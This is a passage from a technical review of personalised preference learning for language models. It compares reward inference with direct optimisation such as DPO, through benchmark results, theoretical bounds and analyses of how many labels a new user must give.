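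They also introduced policy accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the reward and the fixed model together give the response the user chose a higher decoding score, added up over all the words, than the other response. The table gives results on TL;DR for new users, with a 135-million-parameter reward model guiding a 1.7-billion-parameter policy.

| Method | Reward accuracy | Policy accuracy |
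|---|---|---|
| LoRe | 82.6% | 81.0% |
| Separate network for each user | 76.8% | 55.1% |
| Pooled reward | 73.7% | 60.3% |
| VPL | 68.7% | 60.7% |
| PReF | 65.3% | 49.7% |
| GenARM, a pooled reward that scores word by word | 53.7% | 62.6% |
| Fixed model with no reward | – | 64.6% |

Rezk and colleagues measured the agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if they match completely and 0 if they are unrelated. τ was between 0.08 and 0.31, depending on the size of the policy. At 0.08, the method with the higher reward accuracy also has the higher policy accuracy in about 54% of pairs, and at 0.31 in about 66%. These estimates are rough because only eight methods had both scores.

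On TL;DR, LoRe had the highest reward accuracy and policy accuracy of the methods that can guide decoding. Its policy accuracy stayed at about 81% with all three sizes of policy. PAL had a higher reward accuracy, 87.0%, but can't guide decoding. The dataset suits LoRe because its users have two styles of preference and LoRe used two components.

On PRISM, no personal reward beat the pooled one. The pooled reward scored 77.9%, and the personal ones ranged from 52.8% for a separate network per user to 74.3% for PReF. These figures come from one pair for each of 139 new users, so each has a margin of error of about 7 or 8 points. On the full test set, the personal rewards scored 49.1% to 62.7%, and the pooled reward scored 64.5%, less than 2 points ahead of PReF.

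The link between reward accuracy and policy accuracy was also weak on PRISM, with τ between 0.17 and 0.29. Rezk and colleagues highlight that VPL had the highest policy accuracy even though its reward accuracy was 9.5 points below the pooled reward's. But VPL led only with the two smaller policies and was slightly behind with the two larger ones. All the differences were small compared with the variation between runs, so the result is closer to a tie than to a reversal of the reward-accuracy ranking.

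LoRe scored only 56.5% to 60.3% on the full PRISM test set. Rezk and colleagues also report that its released code doesn't reproduce the gains that Bose and colleagues claimed on PRISM, which they attribute to a problem in how the code prepared the data. Their version of LoRe is not an exact replication, because it trained a small reward model from scratch, whereas Bose and colleagues started from a strong existing one. But Lee and colleagues had also found no advantage for LoRe on PRISM, so the 10-point gain is not reliable evidence that personal rewards can work with very few labels.

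### Pref-LaMP and the quality of generated text

A system may rank two existing responses correctly and still write a poor one. Pref-LaMP tests the writing by comparing generated titles for scientific papers with the titles the researchers gave them. It has 485 training users and 126 new users, with about 49 labelled pairs each. In each pair, the chosen title is the researcher's own and the rejected title comes from a paper on a similar subject.

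The table shows ROUGE-1 for policies of different sizes. In-context learning used eight of the user's examples, and every reward model had half a billion parameters.

| Policy size | No adaptation | Random examples | Retrieved examples | Best pooled reward | Best personal reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 40.3 | 38.2 | 40.0 | 41.4 | 41.4 |
| 1.5B | 43.8 | 43.1 | 44.0 | 45.5 | 45.5 |
| 3B | 44.9 | 45.6 | 46.8 | 45.1 | 45.2 |
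| 7B | 45.5 | 47.4 | 48.9 | 46.0 | 46.0 |

Retrieved examples worked best with the two larger policies, most likely because larger models make better use of examples in the prompt. Reward-guided methods worked best with the two smaller ones. The best personal reward and the best pooled reward performed equally well at every model size, so the small gains from reward-guided decoding did not come from personalisation.

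Neither ranking measure predicted the quality of the titles, as measured by ROUGE-1. Across the four policy sizes, τ between reward accuracy and ROUGE-1 ranged from −0.15 to −0.11, and τ between policy accuracy and ROUGE-1 ranged from −0.16 to −0.02. Two of the pooled rewards had a reward accuracy of about 85%, although one scores only the end of a response and the other averages its scores over all the words. With the 3B policy, averaging raised policy accuracy from 68% to 78%, which suggests that scoring unfinished text is part of the reason reward accuracy and policy accuracy are only weakly linked. But averaging also lowered ROUGE-1 from 45.1 to 36.4.

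Rezk and colleagues conclude that developers should use in-context learning with retrieval for models of 3 billion parameters or more. Their evidence supports this for reward-guided decoding on this task, but not for the full two-stage method, because they did not train any policy by reinforcement learning on the inferred rewards. Their reward models, which had to learn each user's taste from the labels, were also only one-fourteenth the size of the 7B model that interpreted the examples in its prompt.

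Pref-LaMP is also an unusual test. Someone who doesn't know the researcher can often pick the right title by checking which one fits the paper, so the labels contain little information about personal taste. But the researcher's earlier titles are very good examples for writing a new one. Requests to an assistant rarely come with such close precedents, and labelled pairs may be less useful in the prompt than the user's own writing. In Singh and colleagues' tests, for instance, an untrained 3B model gained much less from labels in its prompt than FSPO did. Rezk and colleagues also didn't try examples from other researchers, so their results can't show how much of the benefit of retrieval came from using the researcher's own work.

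The study also does not establish how run-time methods compare with direct training. It reports the same score for personalised DPO, 40.7, at all four policy sizes, so that score appears to come from a single small policy.

### Choosing the best of several responses

A system can avoid scoring unfinished text by writing several complete responses and letting a personal reward model pick one. In theory, this could help a great deal. Zhang and He (2026), in *Test-Time Personalization*, show that if a user's true rewards for a model's responses have an average of μ and a spread of σ, then always picking the best of N responses gives an average reward of at most

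μ + cσ√(ln N)

where c is about 1.4. Going from 5 responses to 30 raises the possible gain over a random pick by about 45%. For a real reward model, they multiply this gain by ρ, the correlation between its scores and the true rewards. If ρ is zero, extra responses don't help, and if it is negative they make the result worse.

Zhang and He's experiments covered five writing tasks, using 20 or 30 users per task with especially long histories. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote 30 responses to each request, with retrieved examples in its prompt. The reward models learned to predict each response's ROUGE score against the user's real text, so they needed no preference labels. Ordinary reward models often did little better than picking a response at random, and Zhang and He identified two reasons for this.

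One reason is that a personal reward model can collapse, giving nearly the same score to every response. This happened for 25% of users on product reviews, mostly when a user's responses were all of similar quality and gave the model little to learn from. The pooled reward never collapsed on that task. The other is that a reward model can rank the responses to a request backwards. On titles, the pooled reward did this for 46% of requests and the personal rewards for 37%.

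Zhang and He combine the two problems in a formula for the effective correlation:

(1 − α) · [(1 − b) · ρ₊ − b · |ρ₋|]

Here α is the share of users for whom the reward model collapses, and b is the share of requests it ranks backwards. The average correlation is ρ₋ on those requests and ρ₊ on the rest. If α is 20%, b is 30%, ρ₊ is 0.5 and ρ₋ is −0.3, the effective correlation is 0.8 × (0.35 − 0.09) = 0.21, less than half of ρ₊.

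Their fix is a reward model that predicts both a score m and a variance v, the latter showing how uncertain the score is. For a response with a true score of s, it minimises

½ log v + (s − m)² / (2v)

The pull on the predicted score is (m − s)/v, so uncertain examples have less influence. An error of 0.2 produces a pull of 2 when the variance is 0.1 and 0.5 when it is 0.4. The reward model can therefore assign a high variance to examples it can't predict well, instead of giving every response the same score or learning false patterns. The system uses only the predicted score to pick a response.

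On average across the five tasks, this reduced collapse from 15% of users to none, and backward rankings from 25% of requests to 6%. The effective correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.61, compared with 0.20 for the pooled reward. With 30 responses, the new reward model achieved 51% to 84% of the gain from perfect selection. On three of the five tasks, it needed only 5 to 10 responses to beat a policy with extra weights trained for each user.

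These results qualify Rezk and colleagues' advice, because using a personal reward to choose between complete responses improved on retrieved examples. Zhang and He also gave a general-purpose language model a description of the user and had it choose instead. It was no better than chance at recognising which response matched the user's style, which is a reason for caution about win rates that depend on similar judges.

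However, the fix trains a separate reward model for each user, which brings back much of the training that run-time methods are meant to avoid. It also needs a long history of the user's own writing, so it can't serve new users. Writing many responses to each request also takes extra time and computation, and Rezk and colleagues consider the delay too long for personalised text generation.

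## Whether reward inference needs more or less preference data in theory

Experiments rarely isolate the effect of inferring a reward, because the systems they compare also differ in data, size and tuning. Theory can hold these factors fixed. We can assume that the two-stage method and DPO get the same n preference labels and that each finds the exact optimum of its own objective, then compare which policy scores higher under the person's true reward.

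Neither a reward model nor the responses sampled during reinforcement learning can add information to the labels. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) therefore ask why the two-stage method so often does better in practice.

### When both routes lead to the same policy

They first prove that the two routes can produce the same policy. Every policy has an implied reward, which is β times the change in a response's log-probability from the reference policy. They assume that the reward model and the policy's implied reward can represent exactly the same set of reward functions, that optimisation is exact, and that the model is flexible enough to represent the best policy.

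Under these conditions, reward inference fits the reward that makes the labels most probable, and DPO fits the policy whose implied reward does the same. The set of possible rewards is the same for both, so they yield the same reward, and reinforcement learning then produces the corresponding policy. For example, if 73% of labels favour one response over another and nothing else constrains the fit, the reward gap is 1. With β = 0.1, reinforcement learning raises the log-odds between the two responses by 10, and DPO makes the same change directly.

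The result holds for any number of labels, however poorly they cover the possible responses. If one route needs more data than the other, the cause must therefore be a difference between the reward and policy classes, or imperfect optimisation.

### How many weights the labels have to determine

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, study classes of different sizes. They assume a reward and a policy of the form

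r(x, y) = ω · φ(x, y), with d_R features in φ

π(y | x) proportional to exp(θ · ψ(x, y)), with d_P features in ψ

The features are known, and the weights ω and θ are not. The true reward has this form and lies between 0 and 1. Nika and colleagues measure the suboptimality gap, which is the average reward of the best possible policy minus that of the trained one. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their bounds are

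two-stage: β · D + √(d_R / n)

DPO: β · D + d_P / (βn)

D is the divergence between the reward-maximising policy and the reference policy, so β · D accounts for the reward lost to the penalty for moving away from the reference. The omitted factors include how well the labelled pairs cover the features.

The two-stage bound depends on d_R because the labels are used only to estimate the reward's weights. The policy may have many more weights, but the second stage calculates them from the fitted reward. DPO estimates all d_P policy weights from the labels. Its predictions depend on βθ, whose squared error is about d_P/n, so the squared error in θ is about d_P/(β²n). The loss in the penalised objective is roughly β times that, or d_P/(βn).

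For a rough sense of scale, Liu and colleagues list the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model as using 4,096 features to represent a prompt and response. The table compares a policy class of that size with two rewards, one with six components, like PReF's, and one with 4,096 features. It leaves out β · D.

| Labels | Two-stage, 6 features | Two-stage, 4,096 features | DPO, 4,096 features, β = 0.1 | DPO, 4,096 features, tuned β |
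|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.024 | 0.64 | 4.1 | 0.64 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0024 | 0.064 | 0.041 | 0.064 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0008 | 0.020 | 0.004 | 0.020 |

These are relative sizes, not predictions. The entry of 4.1, for example, tells us nothing, since the gap can't exceed 1.

The best β for DPO is about √(d_P/n), which balances the two terms in its bound and makes the second one √(d_P/n). DPO then needs about 680 times (4,096/6) as many labels as the two-stage method with a six-component reward. If the reward also has 4,096 features, the two methods need about the same number. With β fixed at 0.1, the second term in DPO's bound is smaller than the first above about 410,000 labels, but the first stays at 0.1 · D however many labels there are. The two-stage method can set β to zero in this analysis, although in practice that would risk over-optimisation.

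The factor of 680 comes from fitting an unnecessarily flexible policy, not from skipping the reward model. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) point out that if the reward and the policy use the same features for complete responses, they have the same weights to learn and need the same amount of data. A direct method can therefore also need fewer labels if it restricts how the policy can vary between users. The clustered version of personalised DPO does this by using only a few weights per user.

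### When the reward or the policy is too simple

A six-component reward needs fewer labels only if it describes the person's taste well enough. Nika and colleagues show that if the best available reward is wrong by up to ε, the two-stage bound grows by 2ε, and more labels don't reduce this error. In DPO, lowering β as labels accumulate can shrink the corresponding error, provided the policy class can represent the best policy.

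Suppose ε is 0.05. With 10,000 labels, the two-stage figure rises from 0.024 to 0.124, still far below DPO's 0.64. With a million labels, the two-stage figure is 0.102 and DPO's is 0.064. The two are equal at about 380,000 labels. An overly simple reward can therefore be better for a user with twenty labels but worse for a large pooled dataset.

Shi and colleagues work out what happens with unlimited labels, without assuming that rewards are linear.

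| What the classes can represent | Which policy is better |
|---|---|
| True reward and best policy | equally good |
| True reward only | two-stage is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| Best policy only | DPO is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| Neither, but the two classes are equivalent | equally good |
| Neither, and one class is more flexible | either can be better |

In the second row, the policy isn't flexible enough to fully optimise the reward. Reinforcement learning finds the achievable policy that earns the most reward, whereas DPO finds the one that best predicts people's choices in the dataset. DPO may therefore use some of the policy's limited flexibility to rank poor responses that the policy would hardly ever write.

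Online DPO, which in this analysis collects new preference labels on the policy's own responses, doesn't always fix this, but it can beat both methods in the fourth row.

Small experiments with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model were consistent with the theory. The two-stage method beat online DPO when Shi and colleagues froze half of the policy's layers, but lost to it when they instead froze most of the reward model.

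### Why a reward may be easier to learn than a policy

Rewards and policies usually start from the same language model, so it isn't obvious why one should be simpler than the other. Shi and colleagues' explanation is that a policy generates a response one word at a time. It has to choose the first word before the rest of the response exists, and how good that word is depends on how the reference policy would continue.

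Suppose a first word can lead to two responses, with rewards of 0 and 2, and β is 1. If the reference policy produces each response equally often after that word, the value of the word is log(½ · e⁰ + ½ · e²) = 1.43. If it produces the better response only 10% of the time, the value is 0.49. The user's taste is the same in both cases, but the policy has to learn a different value for the first word. A reward model that scores complete responses doesn't need to account for how likely the reference policy was to produce them.

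Shi and colleagues turn this into a proof for responses of two words. The first word has d features, of which only k affect the reward. A reward model can exploit this sparsity, but DPO can't, because the value of the possible second words makes nearly all the first word's weights non-zero. Up to constants, the average squared errors in the reward gaps are

reward model: k · log d / n

DPO: at least d / n, once n is above roughly d²

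With d = 4,096 and k = 6, DPO's error is about 80 times that of the reward estimator. But this estimator is impractical to compute when there are many features. For a practical alternative, the paper proves only an error bound of √(k · log d / n), which in this example is below d/n only up to about 340,000 labels. DPO's lower bound applies only from about 17 million labels, so the theorem doesn't prove an advantage for the practical version.

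Real preferences may also be less sparse than this. Shi and colleagues cite Yao and colleagues' finding that an effective reward model used 4.2% to 7.5% of its features. With 4,096 features, that is 172 to 307, which lowers d/(k · log d) from about 80 to between 1.6 and 2.9. But in Shi and colleagues' own experiment, with training sets of 1,000 to 9,000 labels, an ordinary reward model learned preferences better than DPO's implied reward as the labels became fewer.

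Swamy and colleagues found a similar advantage on the TL;DR summaries. They used the same human labels to train a policy with DPO and to train a reward model. They then generated 25 summaries per prompt with the policy, used the reward model to pick the best and worst, and ran another round of DPO on those pairs. GPT-4o preferred the resulting summaries, although the extra round used no new human labels.

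They tried to rule out other explanations. Both rounds used the same optimiser, so an easier optimisation method can't explain the gain. Adding prompts until the second round had nearly three times as much data barely helped. They concluded that the most likely explanation is that checking a response is simpler than writing one. On this explanation, reward inference finds a fairly simple reward, and reinforcement learning considers only the policies that are best for simple rewards. A reward model much smaller than the policy was about as good at picking summaries as one the same size as the policy, which supports this explanation.

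In a maze, for example, a system that learns the reward needs labels showing that people prefer routes that reach the goal without hitting a wall, whereas one that learns the policy from labels alone needs them to show which way to turn at every position.

### Optimising a policy without any reward model

Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, go further than DPO and drop its formula linking rewards to policies as well. Their algorithm repeats the following steps:

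1. Change the policy's d weights by a small distance μ in a random direction v.
2. Run the original and the changed policy N times each, and pair up the results.
3. Ask M people to judge each pair, and calculate the share p who prefer the changed policy's result.
4. Convert each share into a reward gap, log(p/(1 − p)), and average the N gaps.
5. Move the weights along v in proportion to d/μ times the average gap, or in the opposite direction if the average is negative.

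The algorithm uses the estimated gap only to choose its next update. The update after that needs a new direction and new judgements, whereas a reward model or DPO can reuse old labels throughout training.

Zhang and Ying prove that the total number of judgements needed is at most of the order of d⁸H³/ε⁵, ignoring a logarithmic factor. Here d is the number of weights, H is the number of steps in each attempt at the task, and ε is how close to zero the squared slope of the average reward must be. Doubling the number of weights multiplies this bound by 256, and halving ε multiplies it by 32. The guarantee is only local, so the policy may stop where small changes no longer help, even though a very different policy would do better.

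Zhang and Ying tested the algorithm on a simulated five-by-five grid in which each move had a 40% chance of going the wrong way. It earned an average reward of 1.94, compared with 1.80 for the two-stage method and −4.13 for DPO. They suggest that DPO may have done poorly because it assumes each action has only one possible result, which is true when a language model adds a word to a text but not on this grid, and because it had to stay close to a poor reference policy. Online DPO makes the same assumption about actions and earned 1.71, so that assumption can't explain most of the gap. All the methods had access to 1,000 pairs per update, with 1,000 simulated judgements on each, so the experiment doesn't show that avoiding reward inference saves labels.

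Zhang and Ying don't consider personalisation, but their numbers imply that a single user would have to give a million judgements per update, which would take over 8,000 hours at half a minute each. They also got good results with 100 judgements per pair, but that would still take about 830 hours. Asking only once per pair wouldn't solve the problem, because p would always be 0 or 1 and the estimated gap would be infinite unless the algorithm capped it. Repeated answers from one person are also unlikely to be independent. A fitted model could answer on the user's behalf, but that would bring back reward inference.

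### From one reward to many users

Nika and colleagues, Shi and colleagues, Swamy and colleagues, and Zhang and Ying all assume that every label is based on the same reward, so their results don't automatically apply to a population whose members have different rewards.

Swamy and colleagues' equivalence is the easiest to extend. If the system has a record of who gave each label, it can treat the user's identity u as part of the prompt, and the same argument applies to the reward r(x, u, y) and the policy π(y | x, u).

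The bounds from Nika and colleagues can apply to a new user once the shared components are known and fixed, with n as the number of labels from that user alone. With six components and 20 labels, √(d_R/n) is 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the bound guarantees little at the label counts where PReF did well. It also doesn't cover learning the components, because the reward is then a product of two unknowns and no longer linear. Barreto and colleagues analyse how well the training users represent the population, but don't compare reward inference with direct training. None of these results compares reward inference and direct training on population labels and new-user labels together.

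*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) examines when shared components can be learned at all. As in PReF and LoRe, each person's reward is θᵢ · φ(x, y), where both the personal weights θᵢ and the shared components φ are unknown. Kang assumes that each label is linked to the user who gave it, that the set of users is finite, and that each user's best response to a prompt beats the next best by at least a fixed margin.

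Kang's condition requires users' weights to vary in every direction of φ that could change somebody's best response. A full-rank average of θᵢθᵢᵀ over users is sufficient, which means that every direction in φ matters to at least one user. Suppose the components of φ are length and formality. If every user weights them equally, their choices reveal only the sum of the two, but if some users care more about length and others more about formality, their choices can reveal both.

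Kang measures regret, the total reward lost by recommending something other than each user's best response. When the condition holds, a simple method that keeps refitting the rewards and favouring high-scoring responses has bounded regret, meaning the total loss stays below a fixed limit however long the service runs. When the condition fails, the loss grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds, according to the theorem.

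However, the condition may never fail under Kang's other assumptions. The same people receive the responses and give the labels. If an error in the components changes a user's best response, it also changes the predicted choices for that user, so the user's own labels will eventually reveal it. Kang's other assumptions seem to rule out a series of errors that become ever harder to detect. Kang's result for a fixed dataset also suggests this, since it reaches a fast rate from these assumptions without a stated diversity condition.

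Diversity among the training users matters more for serving people who weren't in the training data. If all the training users weight length and formality equally, a system that learns only the sum of the two can serve them well, but it can't serve a new user who likes long, informal answers. The theorem doesn't cover such users or give the number of labels they would need.

An algorithm with bounded regret can also need a lot of data before it stops making mistakes. Kang simulated ten users and ten components for 400,000 rounds, with one label per round. Most mistakes came early, but even the run that stopped making them soonest made its last one at round 102,781, after about 10,000 labels per user.

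### Labels that don't identify the user

Kang's system uses a record of who gave each label, which many preference datasets lack. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) divide people into types with different rewards and look for the single policy that maximises the average reward across the population. They prove that even an unlimited number of anonymous labels can't identify this policy.

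Suppose two-thirds of people prefer response A to B by 2 points, and the rest prefer B by 6. A wins 59% of comparisons, but B has the higher average reward. If everyone instead preferred A by 0.36 points, A would still win 59% of comparisons, but A would have the higher average reward. No method, with or without a reward model, can use anonymous comparisons of A and B to distinguish these two populations.

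Linking even two labels from the same person helps. Suppose half the population picks A 88% of the time and the other half 12%. If everyone judges the pair twice, about 40% will pick A both times, compared with 25% if everyone is indifferent. People don't have to judge the same pair twice, because a model can learn such joint probabilities from linked labels on different pairs. Shirali and colleagues use the result to estimate how much reward gaps vary between people and to make an approximate correction to DPO's loss.

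Asking users for more than a two-way comparison is another way to link choices. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes work by Chidambaram and colleagues, who argue that two-way comparisons may not be enough to separate groups with different preferences and that three-way feedback may be needed. For example, if half of a population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, every two-way comparison splits evenly, as it would if everyone chose at random. Full rankings would distinguish the two cases, because the two groups would produce only two of the six possible orders, while random choice would produce all six equally often.

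Chidambaram and colleagues' direct method alternates between estimating which type each person belongs to and training a policy for each type. Shirali and colleagues say that the method lacks guarantees and needs additional assumptions to identify the types. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) adds that a forced choice can hide ties, so apparent disagreement may not reflect lasting differences between people.

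Shirali and colleagues also consider the opposite extreme, in which one person of every type labels every pair. A direct method can then find the best shared policy by using only the pairs on which all types agree. This works because the odds of everyone choosing A rather than everyone choosing B are e raised to the sum of their reward gaps, and dividing that sum by the number of types gives the average gap. But it wastes many labels. If four types each choose at random, they agree on 12.5% of pairs, and ten types agree on 0.2%. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any direct loss of this kind that reliably finds the best policy must discard every pair with a disagreement.

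Reward inference avoids this waste. A developer can fit a reward for each type using all of that type's labels, average the rewards, and use the average to relabel the data for DPO. This is the clearest theoretical case in which inferring separate rewards needs less preference data than direct training, although the developer must train and store several reward models. But this case concerns a single policy for all users. Personalised DPO gives the policy information about each user, so the policy can learn from disagreements without averaging them.

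## How many labels a new user has to give

The theoretical bounds guarantee little for a user who gives 20 labels, but counting gives a lower limit on how many labels are needed. A choice between two responses has two possible outcomes, so N choices can distinguish at most 2^N types of user. If PRISM's 1,500 participants all had different tastes, telling them apart would take at least 11 choices, since 2^10 is 1,024 and 2^11 is 2,048. This limit holds even if the system picks each question based on the earlier answers.

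Real users have to give more labels than this because their choices are inconsistent. If a user's answer matches their type with probability p, it carries at most

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. One bit is what a perfectly reliable answer provides when the question splits the possible types evenly. Identifying one of 1,500 equally common types takes log₂ 1,500, or about 10.6 bits.

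| Answers that match the user's type | Most information per answer | Fewest answers for 1,500 types |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 bit | 11 |
| 90% | 0.53 bits | 20 |
| 75% | 0.19 bits | 56 |

A new user also has to give more labels when the questions are uninformative. If 90% of types would choose the same response, even a perfectly reliable answer gives only 0.47 bits of information on average, and it would take at least 23 such questions to tell 1,500 types apart. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *When Personalization Meets Reality* that the five most active TL;DR workers all agreed on 51% of pairs, so about half of randomly chosen pairs wouldn't help to tell these workers apart.

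However, a system doesn't always have to identify a user's exact type. Confusing two people who make the same choice 95% of the time reduces accuracy only slightly, and a common taste takes fewer answers to recognise than a rare one. The number of labels a new user must give therefore depends on how tastes vary in the population, and this variation can be unrealistic in simulated populations.

### Comparisons at 5 to 300 labels

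Shenfeld and colleagues compared PReF, VPL and the prototype-based PAL after 5, 10 and 20 labels from each new user.

| Labels from the new user | PReF | VPL | PAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 78% | 56% |
| 10 | 83% | 80% | 59% |
| 20 | 85% | 80% | 61% |

The paper's text calls this measure AUC-ROC, but the table's caption calls it a win rate. AUC-ROC is more likely to be right, since the text describes testing how well a model predicts choices. AUC-ROC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 50%.

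PReF and VPL perform equally well with five labels, but only PReF improves much with more. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that VPL has difficulty using many examples at once. PReF refits its weights by logistic regression, so each extra label can make them more precise.

This test used simulated users, whose pairs of traits allowed 84 types. Telling 84 types apart takes at least seven answers, so it makes sense that PReF gained more between 5 and 10 labels than between 10 and 20. Barreto and colleagues simulated users who each liked or disliked 13 properties, which allows up to 8,192 types and takes at least 13 answers. This may partly explain why five labels were enough to beat a pooled reward in PReF's test but not in theirs. The number of labels a method seems to need therefore depends partly on how many types of user its designers simulated.

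Dong and colleagues tested with more labels, using 30, 100 or 300 pairs from each new simulated user in PersonalLLM. The best method was group preference optimisation (GPO), which turns each labelled example into a list of numbers and feeds these to a small additional network. The network learns from many users how to predict further choices from a few examples. With 30 to 300 labels, GPO was almost as accurate as separate reward models trained on the full data. Using the reward model of the most similar existing user was only slightly better than using a pooled one.

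GPO's success may not carry over to users who disagree more strongly. On P-SOUPS, whose simulated users have opposing preferences, GPO failed to learn personal preferences, even with more training data. A later study found that it also gave almost no advantage with real people's labels.

Dong and colleagues also measured a "personalization tax", a loss of general ability. They took a reward model that already judged safety and reasoning well and trained it further on one user's preferences at a time. Its safety and reasoning scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, then fell by up to 20%. The large losses occurred on the P-SOUPS and PersonalLLM datasets, where the training had greatly improved predictions of users' choices. On TL;DR, the RewardBench scores and the accuracy of the predictions both barely changed.

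These losses came from training a whole reward model on a user's labels. Methods that adjust only a few weights per user, such as PReF, should be less likely to cause them, because the shared components stay fixed. But the losses show that training on more labels from a user can make a model worse in other ways even when it predicts that user's preferences more accurately.

### Learning a better starting point

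With few labels, a user's weights depend heavily on where their estimation begins. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, use the training users to learn a good starting point. Their method, meta reward modelling, gives each user a weighted sum of two shared components and trains as follows:

1. Start a training user's weights at w₀, which is the same for everybody.
2. Take one step that makes 10% of the user's labels more probable.
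3. Test the adjusted weights on the other 90% of the user's labels.
4. Change w₀ and the components so that users' adjusted weights do better on this test.

A new user's weights also start at w₀, and one or a few gradient steps adjust them. Suppose w₀ is 1 for length and 0.5 for formality, and the user's chosen response scores 1 point lower than the rejected one on length and 2 points higher on formality. The starting weights give both responses the same reward, so the predicted probability of the user's choice is 50%. An ordinary gradient step with a learning rate of 0.5 changes the weights to 0.75 and 1. The chosen response's reward is now 1.25 points higher than the rejected one's, and the predicted probability rises to 78%.

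Training also gives more weight to users whose choices are hard to predict. It multiplies each user's loss by σ((loss − τ)/0.5), where τ is the median loss among the users in that update. A user whose loss is 0.5 above the median gets a weight of 0.73, and one whose loss is 0.5 below it gets 0.27.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on real people's choices. New PRISM users gave labels from an average of about three conversations, and new TL;DR workers gave 50 labels. The TL;DR figures below are for models trained on 100 labels from each training user.

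| Method | PRISM accuracy, new users | TL;DR accuracy, new users |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward | 64.2% | 67.8% |
| GPO | 64.2% | 68.0% |
| VPL | 64.0% | 67.7% |
| PAL | 61.4% | 65.9% |
| LoRe | 63.1% | 68.6% |
| Meta reward modelling | 64.9% | 69.0% |
| Meta reward modelling, newer features | 65.2% | 69.6% |

The last row uses features from a newer pretrained reward model, so the row above it is the fairer comparison. In that row, the advantage over the pooled reward is 0.7 percentage points on PRISM and 1.2 on TL;DR. A personal reward could add only a little on TL;DR, where Dong and colleagues found that the majority choice matched each of their five workers' own choices 81% to 87% of the time.

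Much of this small gain may come from the learned starting point, which may serve as a better pooled reward, rather than from the new users' labels. The method uses Adam, an optimiser whose first step changes each weight by roughly the learning rate, which is 0.001 for PRISM. Unless the component scores are very large, one such step hardly alters a user's reward. When Cai and colleagues trained each user's weights without a learned starting point, accuracy on PRISM fell to 63.1%, below that of the pooled reward. The labels did contribute something, because accuracy rose as new users gave more of them.

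The reported accuracy for the worst-served tenth of new PRISM users was 37.9% with the learned starting point and 36.1% without it. Such figures are hard to interpret when each person has few test pairs. If everyone had a true accuracy of 65% and ten test pairs, the worst tenth would have an accuracy of about 37% by chance alone.

Other evidence from real people also gives little support for any particular number of labels. No personal reward beat the pooled one in Rezk and colleagues' PRISM tests, and the human studies of PReF and FSPO did not include a pooled model for comparison.

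### Storing labels in the model's weights

A system can also put a new user's labelled pairs in the reward model's prompt. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, tested whether the predictions of reward models trained this way depend on which response the user chose. They swapped the chosen and rejected labels in the prompt, so that the pairs described a user with the opposite taste. Only 14% of the previously correct predictions changed.

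The reward models did use the examples in some way. On the two-type version of UltraFeedback-P, adding labelled pairs to the prompt raised a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on its training data from 50% to almost 100%, but its accuracy on test data was only 52%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on shortcuts, such as recognising which questions a user had been asked. If so, extra labels could make a prompt longer without making the predictions more personal. Running the same swap on FSPO would be useful, since its policy is also given labelled pairs in the prompt.

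Their alternative, preference-aligned test-time training (P-TTT), uses each label to change a small set of weights inside the reward model. For each pair, the network produces a numerical summary of the chosen response, k⁺, and of the rejected one, k⁻. The system then updates a weight matrix W:

W ← W + η · v(k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

Here η sets the size of the change, and v is a direction that corresponds to higher rewards in the reward model. A new response scores higher if its summary resembles k⁺ and lower if it resembles k⁻. Suppose the dot product of its summary is 0.8 with k⁺, from the chosen response, and 0.3 with k⁻, from the rejected one. If η is 0.5 and v has a length of 1, the label raises the new response's score by about 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.25. Reversing the label would lower the score by the same amount.

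P-TTT calculates the change from each label directly and adds the changes together, without the repeated training steps of ordinary fine-tuning. It also doesn't reread the user's examples each time it scores a response. As a result, it was 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as putting the labels in the prompt and 6 to 10 times as fast as fine-tuning for each user.

With P-TTT, reversing the user's labels changed 78% of the correct predictions. The rest didn't change because a prediction flips only if the user's labels outweigh what the reward model would have predicted without them. That is often desirable, since a few labels shouldn't make the model predict that somebody prefers factual errors.

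The table shows accuracy with the Llama model. All the users were simulated.

| Method | UltraFeedback-P, two types | UltraFeedback-P, four types | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward | 49.9% | 58.5% | 50.0% |
| Labels in the prompt | 51.9% | 60.1% | 56.0% |
| VPL | 50.2% | 58.6% | 50.0% |
| PLUS | 51.4% | 58.7% | 50.8% |
| Meta reward modelling | 70.7% | 62.3% | 57.4% |
| P-TTT | 74.5% | 64.6% | 62.5% |

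P-TTT's lead over VPL and PLUS may be exaggerated. VPL and PLUS both score close to 50% in Wang and colleagues' tests, but on their own two-type data, Poddar and colleagues reported 74.8% for VPL and Nam and colleagues reported 69.4% for PLUS. Wang and colleagues used the original code and tuned each method, so it is unclear why the older methods did so badly, though the versions of the data may differ.

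The results for meta reward modelling are a better guide to real users. The method beat the pooled reward by 21 points with two simulated types of user that disagree, but by about 1 point with real people on PRISM and TL;DR. P-TTT's advantage could shrink in the same way, and Wang and colleagues did not test it on real people's labels.

### Choosing informative questions

A system can also reduce the number of labels by choosing what to ask. VPL, the method from Poddar and colleagues, compares many sets of response pairs from its existing data and asks the user about every pair in the set whose answers should reveal most about z, its hidden variable. A question is useless if every plausible value of z predicts the same choice. If half of those values predict one response and half the other, a reliable answer rules out half of them.

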